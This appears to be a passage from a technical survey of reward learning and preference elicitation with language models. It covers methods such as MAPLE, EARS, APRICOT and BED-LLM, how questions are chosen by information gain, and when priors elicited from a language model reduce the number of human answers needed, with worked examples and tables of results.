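With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant variable, but about a fifth of the variables it marked were irrelevant. Ambiguous instructions led it to omit some relevant variables and mark more irrelevant ones. Clarifying the instructions removed many of the irrelevant variables but did not reduce the omissions, which are more harmful because they discourage the network from using something the person cares about.

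The soft penalty improved accuracy by up to 15% over a network that received the instruction but no marks, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the shortfall from the best available trajectory was 44.8% smaller with the language model's marks and 59.4% smaller with perfect marks. *Masked IRL* does not strictly separate features from weights, however. The reward network also receives an embedding of the instruction, so language influences how much each variable counts as well as whether it counts.

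### Comparing imagined outcomes

Named features also let a system ask about behaviour that nobody has recorded. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use this when trying out behaviour is expensive or dangerous, as with lockdown rules in a pandemic. They call their method Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS).

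One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. In a structured conversation, they identify objectives people might have, drop those that the available data can't measure, and turn each of the rest into a feature by writing a short Python function. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a trajectory. The program generates trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. A labeller might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The program then fits the weights to the labeller's answers with the Bradley-Terry model or, if the answers contain no errors, finds any weights consistent with all of them.

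Each pair differs in at most two features, which avoids the usual problem of several features changing at once. In the route example, a planner could ask about two routes that differ in safety and speed but have the same view of the lake, although there may be no real pair of roads that offers that comparison.

The drawback is that many imagined trajectories are absurd. Suppose the language model gives the share of the population in critical condition a range of 0 to 1 per step. A uniform draw over the totals then describes, on average, a pandemic in which half the population is critically ill throughout. Such trajectories do no harm if the person's reward function is a weighted sum, because the trade-off between two features is then the same in every trajectory. But people may weigh lockdowns against illness differently in such a catastrophe, and their answers would then give the wrong weights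 for ordinary outbreaks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. They measured how similarly the learned and true reward functions ranked real trajectories, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). A value of 0.74 means the two functions order about 87% of pairs of trajectories the same way. For comparison, they asked the same language model, Gemini 3, to write a reward function directly from a description of the objectives.

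| True reward function | Written directly, realistic description | Written directly, very detailed description | EARS, 2,000 noisy comparisons | EARS, language model compares using the realistic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, first | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, second | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, second | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

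EARS helped most where direct writing failed. On the first insulin task, the language model wrote a poor reward function even from a very detailed description, but it could compare imagined outcomes well enough from a less detailed one for EARS to reach 0.85. This supports the idea that language models are better at judging which of two outcomes fits a description than at writing down the trade-offs. But on the first traffic task, direct writing reached only 0.17 and EARS only 0.20 with the detailed description, and EARS did worse than direct writing with the realistic one.

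The choice of features made a large difference. When the researchers skipped the conversation and drew imagined values for the raw observations instead, the result fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin task and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The raw observations contain many variables irrelevant to any objective, and the program used some of its questions on them.

No people took part in these tests. The labels in the fourth column came from a simulated labeller, and 2,000 comparisons are far more than one person would answer. The simulated labeller also made the task easier. A true reward function scores real trajectories and can't score a list of imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute that used EARS's own features. They fitted it to rankings of the same trajectories they later used to evaluate EARS. The substitute depended only on those features, whereas a real person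 could care about things the features left out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that a study with domain experts is needed to show whether people can reason sensibly about impossible trajectories.

### When a feature is missing

The main objection to this approach is that a system can't give weight to a feature it doesn't have. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the chosen features "dramatically impact the reward functions that can be learned altogether". MAPLE has the same weakness when its feature list is fixed, although the person's instruction may mention what is missing. Projecting onto ten directions in weights to words amounts to a prior that gives zero probability to every other concern, and no number of choices can overcome it.

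Suppose the traveller mainly wants to see the lake, but the planner's only features are safety and speed. The traveller chooses Route A because it runs along the lake, but it is also the safer route. After three such choices, the planner assigns a probability of 0.81 to the cautious hypothesis. It will then recommend a safe road with no view of the lake.

A choice that the features can't explain may not change the planner's beliefs about the weights. Suppose the traveller picks a lakeside route with safety 0.4 and speed 0.3 over an inland route with 0.9 and 0.8. The inland route scores higher by 0.5 under all three hypotheses, so each gives this choice a probability of only 8%. Because the three probabilities are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged, even though the choice is strong evidence that the planner's list of features is incomplete. A designer has to check separately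 whether the person's answers were plausible under any of the weights.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the robot ask for help when its features can't explain a correction. The person teaches the missing feature by guiding the robot from states where it is strong to states where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these motions and adds it to the reward function. In experiments with a robot arm and a simulated user study, the method needed less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward function from demonstrations. It requires the person to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it.

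A language model can take over some of that work. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alternates between using a language model to propose features that the current reward function may lack and fitting a new reward function, then checking whether it explains the person's demonstrations. The method recovered missing features and produced better trajectories than several other methods. But the check can still pass for the wrong reason. In the first lake example, safety fully explains the traveller's choices, so nothing would prompt the program to look for another feature.

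Another option is to drop the list altogether. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot should use known features when they fit, but not be confined to them when a person's corrections match none of them. Its method learns reward functions without predefined features. This usually takes more data, because a network that can use every detail of the scene can also come to rely on irrelevant ones, the problem that *Masked IRL* tries to solve. As a compromise, weights to words could heavily penalise weights outside the named directions instead of removing them. The success of soft masks suggests that this is worth trying, but Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments don't include it.

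Some remedies only search within an existing list of features. Merker and colleagues ask about features that earlier teaching left unclear, which helps only if scenery is already on the list. Imagined comparisons are even more limited, because the person compares two lists of totals and sees only what is on them. Someone comparing two real routes could react to the lake even if the planner had no feature for it.

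Ordinary speech is probably the most direct way to report a missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to revise the list of features and demonstrations to set their weights, on the grounds that language is better at conveying meaning and demonstrations are better at conveying preferences. A traveller could add a feature by saying "I like driving by the lake", even if their choices would never have revealed it. The system still needs some way to measure the new feature. In EARS, for example, the language models discard any objective that the program can't compute from its observations, so if the map data don't record lakes, they would discard the lake feature before anyone could give it a weight.

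## Choosing the next question

A distribution over reward functions also helps a program decide what to ask. If the planner already assigns a very high probability to a traveller being cautious, another choice between a safe route and a fast one will add little information, while a choice that involves scenery might add a lot. An acquisition function scores each possible question by how much information its answer is expected to provide, and the program asks the question with the highest score.

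### Two ways to score a question

The variation ratio measures how hard an answer is to predict. It is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, with probabilities averaged over the current belief. In the route example with a uniform prior, the three hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18 to the answer "A is better". The average is 0.50, so the variation ratio is also 0.50, the highest possible value for a question with two answers.

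Expected information gain measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss:

expected information gain = entropy of the belief now − average entropy of the belief after the answer

Three equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1.585 bits. Whichever route the traveller picks, the posterior probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 in some order, with an entropy of 1.375 bits. The answer therefore provides 0.21 bits of information.

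A second formula gives the same number from the answers instead of the weights:

expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis

For routes A and B this is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) interprets the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second as the person's uncertainty when answering. A good question is one the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

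The variation ratio has no second term. The table compares the two scores on four questions, each with a uniform prior and β = 5. The last column shows a version of the variation ratio that MAPLE uses.

| Question | Safety and speed of the two routes | Variation ratio | Expected information gain (bits) | MAPLE's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
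| A sharper contrast | (1.0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Two equal routes | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One route better on both | (0.9, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.3) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The variation ratio gives the first three questions the same score, although the third provides no information because the traveller can only guess. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the same fault in volume removal, an older rule that chooses questions whose answers would rule out as much of the belief as possible. Volume removal chose pairs of trajectories that were almost indistinguishable.

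Mahmud and colleagues chose the variation ratio for MAPLE because it is easy to calculate and works well. However, their published formula takes the probability of the less likely answer under each weight vector and then averages these probabilities. For routes A and B this gives (0.18 + 0.50 + 0.18) / 3 = 0.29. Two equal routes get the highest possible score, and the sharper contrast scores lower than the pair A and B, which reverses the ranking by information gain. The program may not follow the formula exactly, but if it does, it will favor pairs of nearly equal routes.

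### Skipping questions that people can't answer

MAPLE has a separate step for avoiding hard questions. People who tell MAPLE that a question is too hard can also explain why, for instance that the routes are too similar in safety. The program uses these remarks to select later questions:

1. It lists the pairs of trajectories that the person has not yet compared and sorts them by acquisition score.
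2. It keeps the top K pairs.
3. Starting from the top, it gives a language model each pair together with the person's earlier remarks about difficulty, and asks whether the person could answer.
4. It asks the first question that the language model accepts. If the language model rejects all K, it asks the top-ranked one.

Mahmud and colleagues derive a formula for how often the person will be able to answer:

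success rate = q × Y₁ × (1 − xᴷ) / (1 − x), where x = q(1 − Y₀ − Y₁) + Y₀

Here q is the share of questions that the person can answer, Y₀ is the share of unanswerable questions that the language model rejects, and Y₁ is the share of answerable questions that it accepts. The first question is both answerable and accepted with probability q × Y₁. The language model rejects it, rightly or wrongly, with probability x, and the program then moves to the second question, where the same probabilities apply. Adding up the probabilities of success at the K positions gives the formula. If the language model rejects every question on the list, MAPLE asks the top-ranked one, which the person may be able to answer. The formula counts this case as a failure, so it slightly underestimates the probability of success when K is small.

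When K is large, the success rate is the share of accepted questions that are answerable. It exceeds q only if the language model accepts answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, which requires Y₀ + Y₁ > 1.

In the routing environment, the simulated person could answer 64% of all questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a Y₀ of 0.62 and a Y₁ of 0.72, so x is 0.40. For large K, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.46 / 0.60 = 0.77, but the observed rate was 0.58.

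The prediction was too high because the formula assumes that questions near the top of the list are as easy as the others. When MAPLE chose the top-ranked question without consulting the language model, the person could answer it only 43% of the time. With q = 0.43, the formula predicts 0.59, almost exactly what Mahmud and colleagues observed. They conclude that the variation ratio tends to select harder questions. The published version of the score would have this effect, because the simulated person could not answer when two trajectories were too similar in the features that mattered most.

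Raising the success rate from 43% to 58% produces four or five more answers over 30 questions. MAPLE with this step was the most accurate method in both environments, by a clear margin in routing. In HomeGrid, the person could answer only about 20% of the top-ranked questions. The language model's help added just two or three answers over 30 questions there, and accuracy improved only slightly.

The choice of language model matters greatly. Mahmud and colleagues measured Y₀ and Y₁ for five models on 500 questions. The table uses their routing rates with q = 0.43 and a large K. The last column gives the probability that the program asks the highest-ranked question that the person can answer, calculated with another of their formulas. Without a language model, both probabilities would be 0.43.

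| Language model | Y₀ | Y₁ | Predicted success rate | Predicted chance of asking the best answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Mistral 7B fails the condition in both environments, with sums of 0.95 and 0.94, so following its advice would lead to slightly more unanswerable questions than ignoring it. Yet this model was good enough to supply the prior in most of the MAPLE experiments. GPT-4o would give the highest success rate, but it rejects more than half of the questions that the person could have answered, so the program would often skip the most informative of these and ask something easier.

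A softer approach weighs the information in an answer against the chance of getting one. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) includes the probability of a response in the expected information gain. In the route example, the sharper contrast has an expected gain of 0.39 bits if the traveller answers. If the chance of an answer is only 40%, and silence gives no information, the expected gain falls to 0.16 bits, less than the 0.21 bits from an easier question that always gets an answer. A program that compares these numbers can still ask a hard question when the answer would be informative enough, whereas MAPLE's filter accepts or rejects each question without considering how much information it would provide.

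A failure to answer can be evidence about the weights. A traveller who cannot choose between A and B probably gives safety and speed similar weights. MAPLE uses remarks about difficulty to choose later questions but leaves them out of the formula for the weights.

### Asking about features in ordinary language

MAPLE can only ask about recorded trajectories. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) introduced OPEN, a system that writes its own questions, and tested it on recommending news articles.

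OPEN's hypotheses are weight vectors, as in MAPLE, but the language model contributes less to the prior. GPT-4 lists ten features that may matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each weight has a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so the program doesn't initially assume that the reader likes or dislikes science. The ranking affects only the width of each curve, and the last feature's curve is at most a tenth as wide as the first's. The first questions will therefore tend to be about the features GPT-4 ranked highly.

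Each question compares two imaginary articles, each with two of the ten features. There are 45 ways to choose two features and 990 possible pairs of articles, few enough for the program to calculate the expected information gain of every pair. GPT-4 then turns the pair with the highest gain into an ordinary question and writes two example articles. The reader's answer updates a collection of sampled weight vectors through the Bradley-Terry model.

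Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then picked one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The researchers scored each version by how much its accuracy improved over the conversation, giving more credit for early improvement. This score doesn't count the accuracy the system had before the first answer, so it tests the questions and updates rather than the prior.

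OPEN improved more than any of the versions that relied on prompting. Since the researchers varied the questions and the predictions separately, the study also gives some indication of why:

- With the same Bayesian model making the predictions, questions chosen by information gain worked better than comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself.
- With the same questions, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the conversation.
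- When participants received the questions as raw lists of features instead of ordinary sentences, performance was much worse.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, its open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons from either source. People can say more in a sentence than by choosing A or B, but OPEN cannot convert a free answer into evidence about the weights. Some participants still complained that the open-ended questions were repetitive, and one wrote that the chatbot "continued to ask the same exact question in the same way".

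### Short lists of products and sentences

A hypothesis can assign rewards directly to items instead of using a weight vector. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) treated shopping as a search for one product out of ten, such as the right phone case. Under each hypothesis, one product has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. All ten hypotheses start with equal probability.

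GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and uses the product descriptions to judge which answers fit each product. The program then picks the question that should leave the least entropy. If every product implies a definite answer, an even split is best. With ten equally likely products, a question that splits them five and five provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single product from the other nine provides 0.47 bits.

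The researchers compared this with two ways of prompting GPT-4 to ask the questions itself, one of which told it to reason before each question. They ran 150 shopping tasks, with another copy of GPT-4 acting as the customer. The program's questions worked better from the second question onwards, and three of them gave better results than four from either prompted version. The program also worked better when near misses earned partial credit, which its hypotheses did not allow for.

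This method treats answers as certain, so one mistaken "no" permanently eliminates the right product.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a robot system that learns how someone likes to arrange a fridge, uses hypotheses that are harder to list in advance. It watches two demonstrations and prompts GPT-4 for several preferences that would explain them, each written as an ordinary sentence. One might be that fruit belongs on the top shelf, and another that fruit should stay together on any shelf. The program keeps five candidates and gives each a probability of 0.2.

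For every pair of candidate preferences, a language model writes two yes-or-no questions that could tell them apart, 20 in all. In a separate prompt, a language model answers each question as if it held each preference in turn. The program converts the model's relative confidence in "yes" and "no" into a probability, so an answer that is unexpected under a candidate makes that candidate less likely without necessarily eliminating it. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

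To decide when to stop asking questions, APRICOT uses a planner to work out where to put the groceries under each candidate. It stops when one of these plans would satisfy the candidates almost as well as the best plan for each, with an average shortfall of at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if there is no juice to put away, the robot doesn't need to know where the juice goes. Information gain alone doesn't account for this, because an answer can be informative without changing what the robot does.

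Wang and colleagues tested the questions on 100 simulated cases:

| Method | Correct preference found | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT model infers the preference without asking | 35% | 0 |
| Prompted model asks and decides | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Prompted model asks and decides, given the same five candidates | 43% | about 4 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

The third row is the most useful comparison, because APRICOT started from the same candidates. Its extra 15 percentage points must therefore come from how it chose questions, updated its beliefs and decided when to stop.

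Lowering the stopping threshold made the program ask more questions, but its accuracy on the two most complex kinds of preference fell. One reason is that the language models playing the user sometimes answered wrongly, either in the program's calculations or in the test itself. These wrong answers caused about 36% of the failures. More than half of these failures came from wrong answers in the test, so real users might get better results.

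In another 26% of the failures, the true preference was missing from the five candidates. As with a missing feature, no question about the five can reveal that they are all wrong.

### Generating and filtering hypotheses

One remedy is to let the list change during the conversation. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) does this for Twenty Questions, where the program must identify a hidden animal, celebrity or object without being given a list of possible targets.

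Before each question, BED-LLM prompts a language model for a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. It then checks each one against every earlier answer, discards any that are inconsistent and gives the rest equal probability. It keeps the remaining hypotheses for the next round, and the language model generates new ones to replace those discarded.

The language model also generates questions and estimates the probability of each answer under a given hypothesis. BED-LLM uses these probabilities in the second formula for expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate why both terms matter with a game in which the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the person's identity is known, so the expected information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether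 the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has almost as much entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits remain once the identity is known, so the gain is only 0.01 bits. A program that considered only the entropy of the answer would rate the two questions almost equally.

The next table shows success rates with GPT-4o, using 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
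| Prompted to ask | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompted to reason, then ask | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Language model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most unpredictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Choudhury and colleagues report that BED-LLM achieved an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over prompting. Information gain explains only part of this. Without filtering, BED-LLM did worse than simple prompting on animals and things, because the language model kept proposing hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too soon. This supports updating on people's choices with Bayes' rule, as MAPLE does, instead of giving the whole conversation to a language model. But MAPLE still relies on the language model to interpret a growing set of remarks, where similar errors could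 occur.

Comparing two versions of BED-LLM gives some evidence on whether language models are better at supplying P(L | w) or P(w | L). In the standard version, the model estimates how likely an answer is under each hypothesis, which corresponds to P(L | w). In the alternative, it estimates which hypotheses would be likely given a hypothetical answer, which corresponds to P(w | L). With GPT-4o, the alternative succeeded on only 70% of animals, 55% of celebrities and 26% of things. Choudhury and colleagues explain that estimating the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer is much easier than estimating uncertainty over every animal that might fit it.

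This is evidence for the likelihood view, but only for choosing questions, because both versions used the same filtered hypotheses as their current belief. The answers were also short, and the likelihood loses much of this advantage with free-form remarks because they can take so many forms.

Twenty Questions is also much easier to score than a person's taste. In a second experiment, the hidden target was a paragraph describing someone's taste in films. The program asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the language model playing the user then rated. Across 200 simulated users, BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from a prompted model, but prompting was more competitive than in Twenty Questions. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer gave no improvement over prompting. Someone's favourite ice cream, for example, is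 hard to predict but reveals nothing about which films they like.

### When informative questions backfire

In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) found that maximising information gain can slow learning when a language model has to keep supplying new hypotheses. Their learner tried to find a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100, such as "multiples of 4", by asking whether particular numbers fit. Its hypotheses were short Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

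The study compared three strategies for choosing the next number. The first maximised expected information gain. The second, the positive test strategy, picked a number that should fit the current best hypothesis; psychologists often call this strategy confirmation bias. The third picked at random. The table gives how many questions each strategy needed, up to a limit of 50.

| Hidden rule | Random | Positive tests | Information gain |
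|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Squares | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | more than 50 | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |

Information gain was the slowest method on the four easy rules, where random numbers were at least as good as either alternative. It was the fastest or tied for fastest on the four harder rules, because the learner needed counterexamples to reject rules that were nearly right. None of the methods found "one less than a prime", probably because the language model almost never proposed it.

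Chari and Pattanaik attribute the slow results on easy rules to the programs the language model writes after an informative answer. Such an answer eliminates many of the existing programs at once, so the model has to write others that fit all the answers so far, and these are often invalid or far too specific. The formula for information gain does not account for this, because it is calculated only over the hypotheses already on the list.

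In one run, the hidden rule was "multiples of 4", which was also the learner's first guess. The learner asked about 64 and 32, received "yes" both times, and became almost certain that the rule was "powers of 2". It needed three more questions to find a number that contradicted this rule. A system that stopped at 95% confidence, Chari and Pattanaik's criterion, would have stopped with the wrong rule.

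The likelihood may also have contributed to this mistake. It treats each number that fits as a random example of the rule, which favours narrow rules. There are 7 powers of 2 in the range and 26 multiples of 4, so each "yes" makes powers of 2 look almost four times as likely relative to multiples of 4. But the learner chose 64 and 32 itself, and both rules predict "yes" for them, so these answers should not have favoured either rule. This assumption, rather than the language model's poor replacements, could therefore explain some of the delay. The table reports a single count for each rule and method, so small differences mean little.

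Whether the problem arises depends on where new hypotheses come from. MAPLE and OPEN avoid it because sampling algorithms generate their new weight vectors, and APRICOT avoids it because it never replaces its five candidates. BED-LLM needs replacements from a language model, yet information gain worked well there, perhaps because naming another European celebrity is easier than writing another program that fits every answer. Chari and Pattanaik suggest two remedies, which they have not tested. A system could penalise questions that are likely to leave the language model without valid proposals, or it could start with safe questions and switch to more informative ones when progress stalls.

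## Whether the prior reduces the number of human answers needed

A prior elicited from a language model should reduce the number of answers a system needs, because the system starts closer to the person's true reward function. In MAPLE's routing simulation, an instruction alone gave better predictions than ten comparisons without an instruction. But if the prior is wrong about what the person wants, the system needs extra answers to correct it.

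### When an informative prior beats a flat one

With only a few answers, the estimated weights depend heavily on chance, and another few answers from the same person could give quite different weights. Statisticians call this variance. A prior reduces variance by pulling every estimate towards the same centre. If that centre is wrong, the prior also introduces bias, a consistent error in one direction.

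Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, work out when the trade pays off in linear regression, which predicts a number such as a house price from a weighted sum of features plus noise. The result assumes orthogonal features, meaning that they vary independently in the data, so each coefficient can be treated separately. Let d be the distance from the prior's centre to the true coefficient, t the prior's variance, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of data points. The expected squared error of the estimate is

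(σ⁴d² + nσ²t²) / (σ² + nt)²

The part with d comes from bias and the rest from variance. A flat prior has no bias, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. Requiring the first expression to be no larger than σ²/n and multiplying out, most terms cancel and leave

n(d² − 2t) ≤ σ²

The informative prior is at least as accurate as the flat one as long as this holds. With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

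| Data points | Flat prior | Centre off by 0.4 | Centre off by 0.5 | Centre off by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0103 | 0.0165 |

A prior centred 0.4 from the truth never hurts, because d² is smaller than 2t. A prior that is off by 0.5 makes no difference at 20 data points and hurts beyond that, and one that is off by 1.0 hurts from the second data point. The prior is safe at every sample size if its centre is within about 1.4 prior standard deviations of the truth. A designer can make a doubtful guess safer by widening the prior, but a wider prior also saves fewer human answers.

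By the same formula, a prior with an error of 0.4 saves about six data points at the start and about four once there are many, so its relative value falls as data accumulate. A bad prior can lose many more data points than this. With a prior error of 1.0, 100 data points give only the accuracy that a flat prior would reach with about 60.

However, a flat prior is a weak baseline. Many systems instead use a normal prior centred on zero, which also reduces variance. Zou and Liu show that when two such priors have the same width, the elicited one is more accurate at every sample size exactly when its centre is closer to the truth than zero is. If the true coefficient is 1.2 and the language model guesses 0.2, a prior centred on that guess soon does worse than a flat prior, but it is always more accurate than a prior of the same width centred on zero.

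This analysis is only a guide for comparisons, which follow a logistic model and usually involve several features at once. The trade-off between variance and bias still applies, but the break-even points will differ.

### A wrong prior for the traveller

In the route example, suppose the traveller is cautious, with weights (0.8, 0.2), but the language model gives the cautious, balanced and hurried hypotheses probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The traveller then answers "A is better" to every query about the two routes. As before, β = 5.

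| Answers so far | Cautious | Balanced | Hurried | Cautious, from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The cautious hypothesis becomes more probable than the hurried one only after two answers, because it starts 16 times less probable and each answer multiplies its odds by about 4.5. After one answer, a planner that maximises average reward would still recommend route B, even though the traveller has said that A is better.

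With the wrong prior, it takes six answers to get past 0.81, the level a uniform prior reaches after three, so the mistake adds three answers. When the language model read "safety matters most" correctly, it saved about two. With errors of this size, the model would therefore have to be right more often than wrong to avoid increasing the average number of answers needed.

Six answers is also the best case, because a cautious traveller says "A is better" only 82% of the time, and each "B is better" cancels one of those answers. A program that chooses its own questions may not ask about these routes. Under the wrong prior, the expected information gain from asking about them falls from 0.21 bits to 0.10, because the program already assigns a high probability to one answer.

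### An audit on regression problems

Zou and Liu's audit is the most careful test so far of how often language models get the centre right, though it covers regression coefficients, not human preferences. They gave language models a description of a dataset and its features, and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. The main model, claude-opus-4-7, answered three times for each of five benchmarks. They used a smaller model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, for the prior on a sixth benchmark and for most of the additional tests.

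On each benchmark, the researchers drew 100 small random samples of each size, fitted the regression with each prior, and measured prediction error on rows outside the sample. They compared the elicited prior with the best of several priors centred on zero, some with widths estimated from the data. This is a tough standard, since an analyst who had to pick one of these priors in advance would sometimes pick a worse one. The table gives the errors with 20 training rows on the four benchmarks with a numeric target.

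| Benchmark | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York home sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, simulated prices | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real prices | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Zou and Liu count New York as a clear gain and the next two as marginal. The loss on real California prices comes from a few extreme test points. On points within the range of the training data, the language model's prior had the lowest error, 0.686 compared with 0.705 for the best alternative. Whether the prior helped on the California data therefore depends on how much a user cares about rare, large errors.

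The gains also faded quickly. In New York, the reduction in error fell from 5.8% with 20 sales to 2.2% with 50, and disappeared by 100. With 20 sales, using the elicited prior instead of the best alternative reduced error about a third as much as giving the alternative 30 more sales did. Since error usually falls fastest at first, the prior was probably worth fewer than ten extra sales.

The other two benchmarks have yes-or-no outcomes, so their logistic likelihood is closer to the one used for comparisons. On breast-cancer diagnosis with 20 cases, claude-opus-4-7's prior lowered the log-loss from 0.279 to 0.247, but gemini-3.1-flash-lite's raised it to 0.323. For the last benchmark, the researchers drew the true coefficients at random so that real-world knowledge could not help. The main model's prior gave a log-loss 0.095 higher than that of a standard bell-curve prior centred on zero.

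### Where the knowledge comes from

A language model may have been trained on a famous dataset and have memorized the coefficients. The New York benchmark rules out memorization of individual rows, because it contains 1,434 sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training data end. The model could still have memorized older relationships, such as the one between floor area and price.

Zou and Liu also replaced the names of the features with labels such as "feature_1". The main model then returned the same uninformative prior every time, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every coefficient. The gain therefore depends on meaningful names, though without them the model at least did not produce arbitrary estimates. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) similarly reports that adding a language model's predictions to a system's data helps in domains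 where the model has real knowledge and hurts where the features are opaque.

Three further problems tested whether the smaller model could work out coefficients that appear in no text. One concerned the pressure drop in a pipe, and the prompt described the setting without giving the formula. Across the three problems, the model gave every relevant feature a coefficient with the right sign and every irrelevant feature a coefficient of exactly zero, but it got the magnitudes wrong. With 20 data points, its prior beat the best-performing alternative by 5.4% and 7.2% on two problems and tied with it on the third. MAPLE needs the magnitudes as well as the signs, and the language model in *Residual Reward Models* also got the magnitudes wrong.

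The researchers tested the smaller model on 18 outside problems, chosen by written rules to avoid picking favourable ones. With 20 training rows, the elicited centre clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and hurt on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions don't match how the numbers were generated, which should be rare with human preferences. Even so, the possible losses were much larger than the possible gains.

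### From coefficients to preferences

In the audit, the language model is given the task but no evidence about the particular case. This is closer to *Agentic-Priors* without a user profile than to MAPLE, where the person has also said what they want. A statement like "I'm in no hurry" is direct evidence about how the person trades time against everything else, so MAPLE's prior should usually be centred closer to the truth. Each comparison also gives at most one bit, less than a house price does. A good prior could therefore stay useful for longer than the audit suggests.

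Each of Zou and Liu's datasets has one set of coefficients to find, but people differ, so a prior based on general knowledge can be exactly right about the average traveller and still be wrong about most individuals. An instruction reduces this error only if the person describes their wishes accurately, as MAPLE's simulated people always did.

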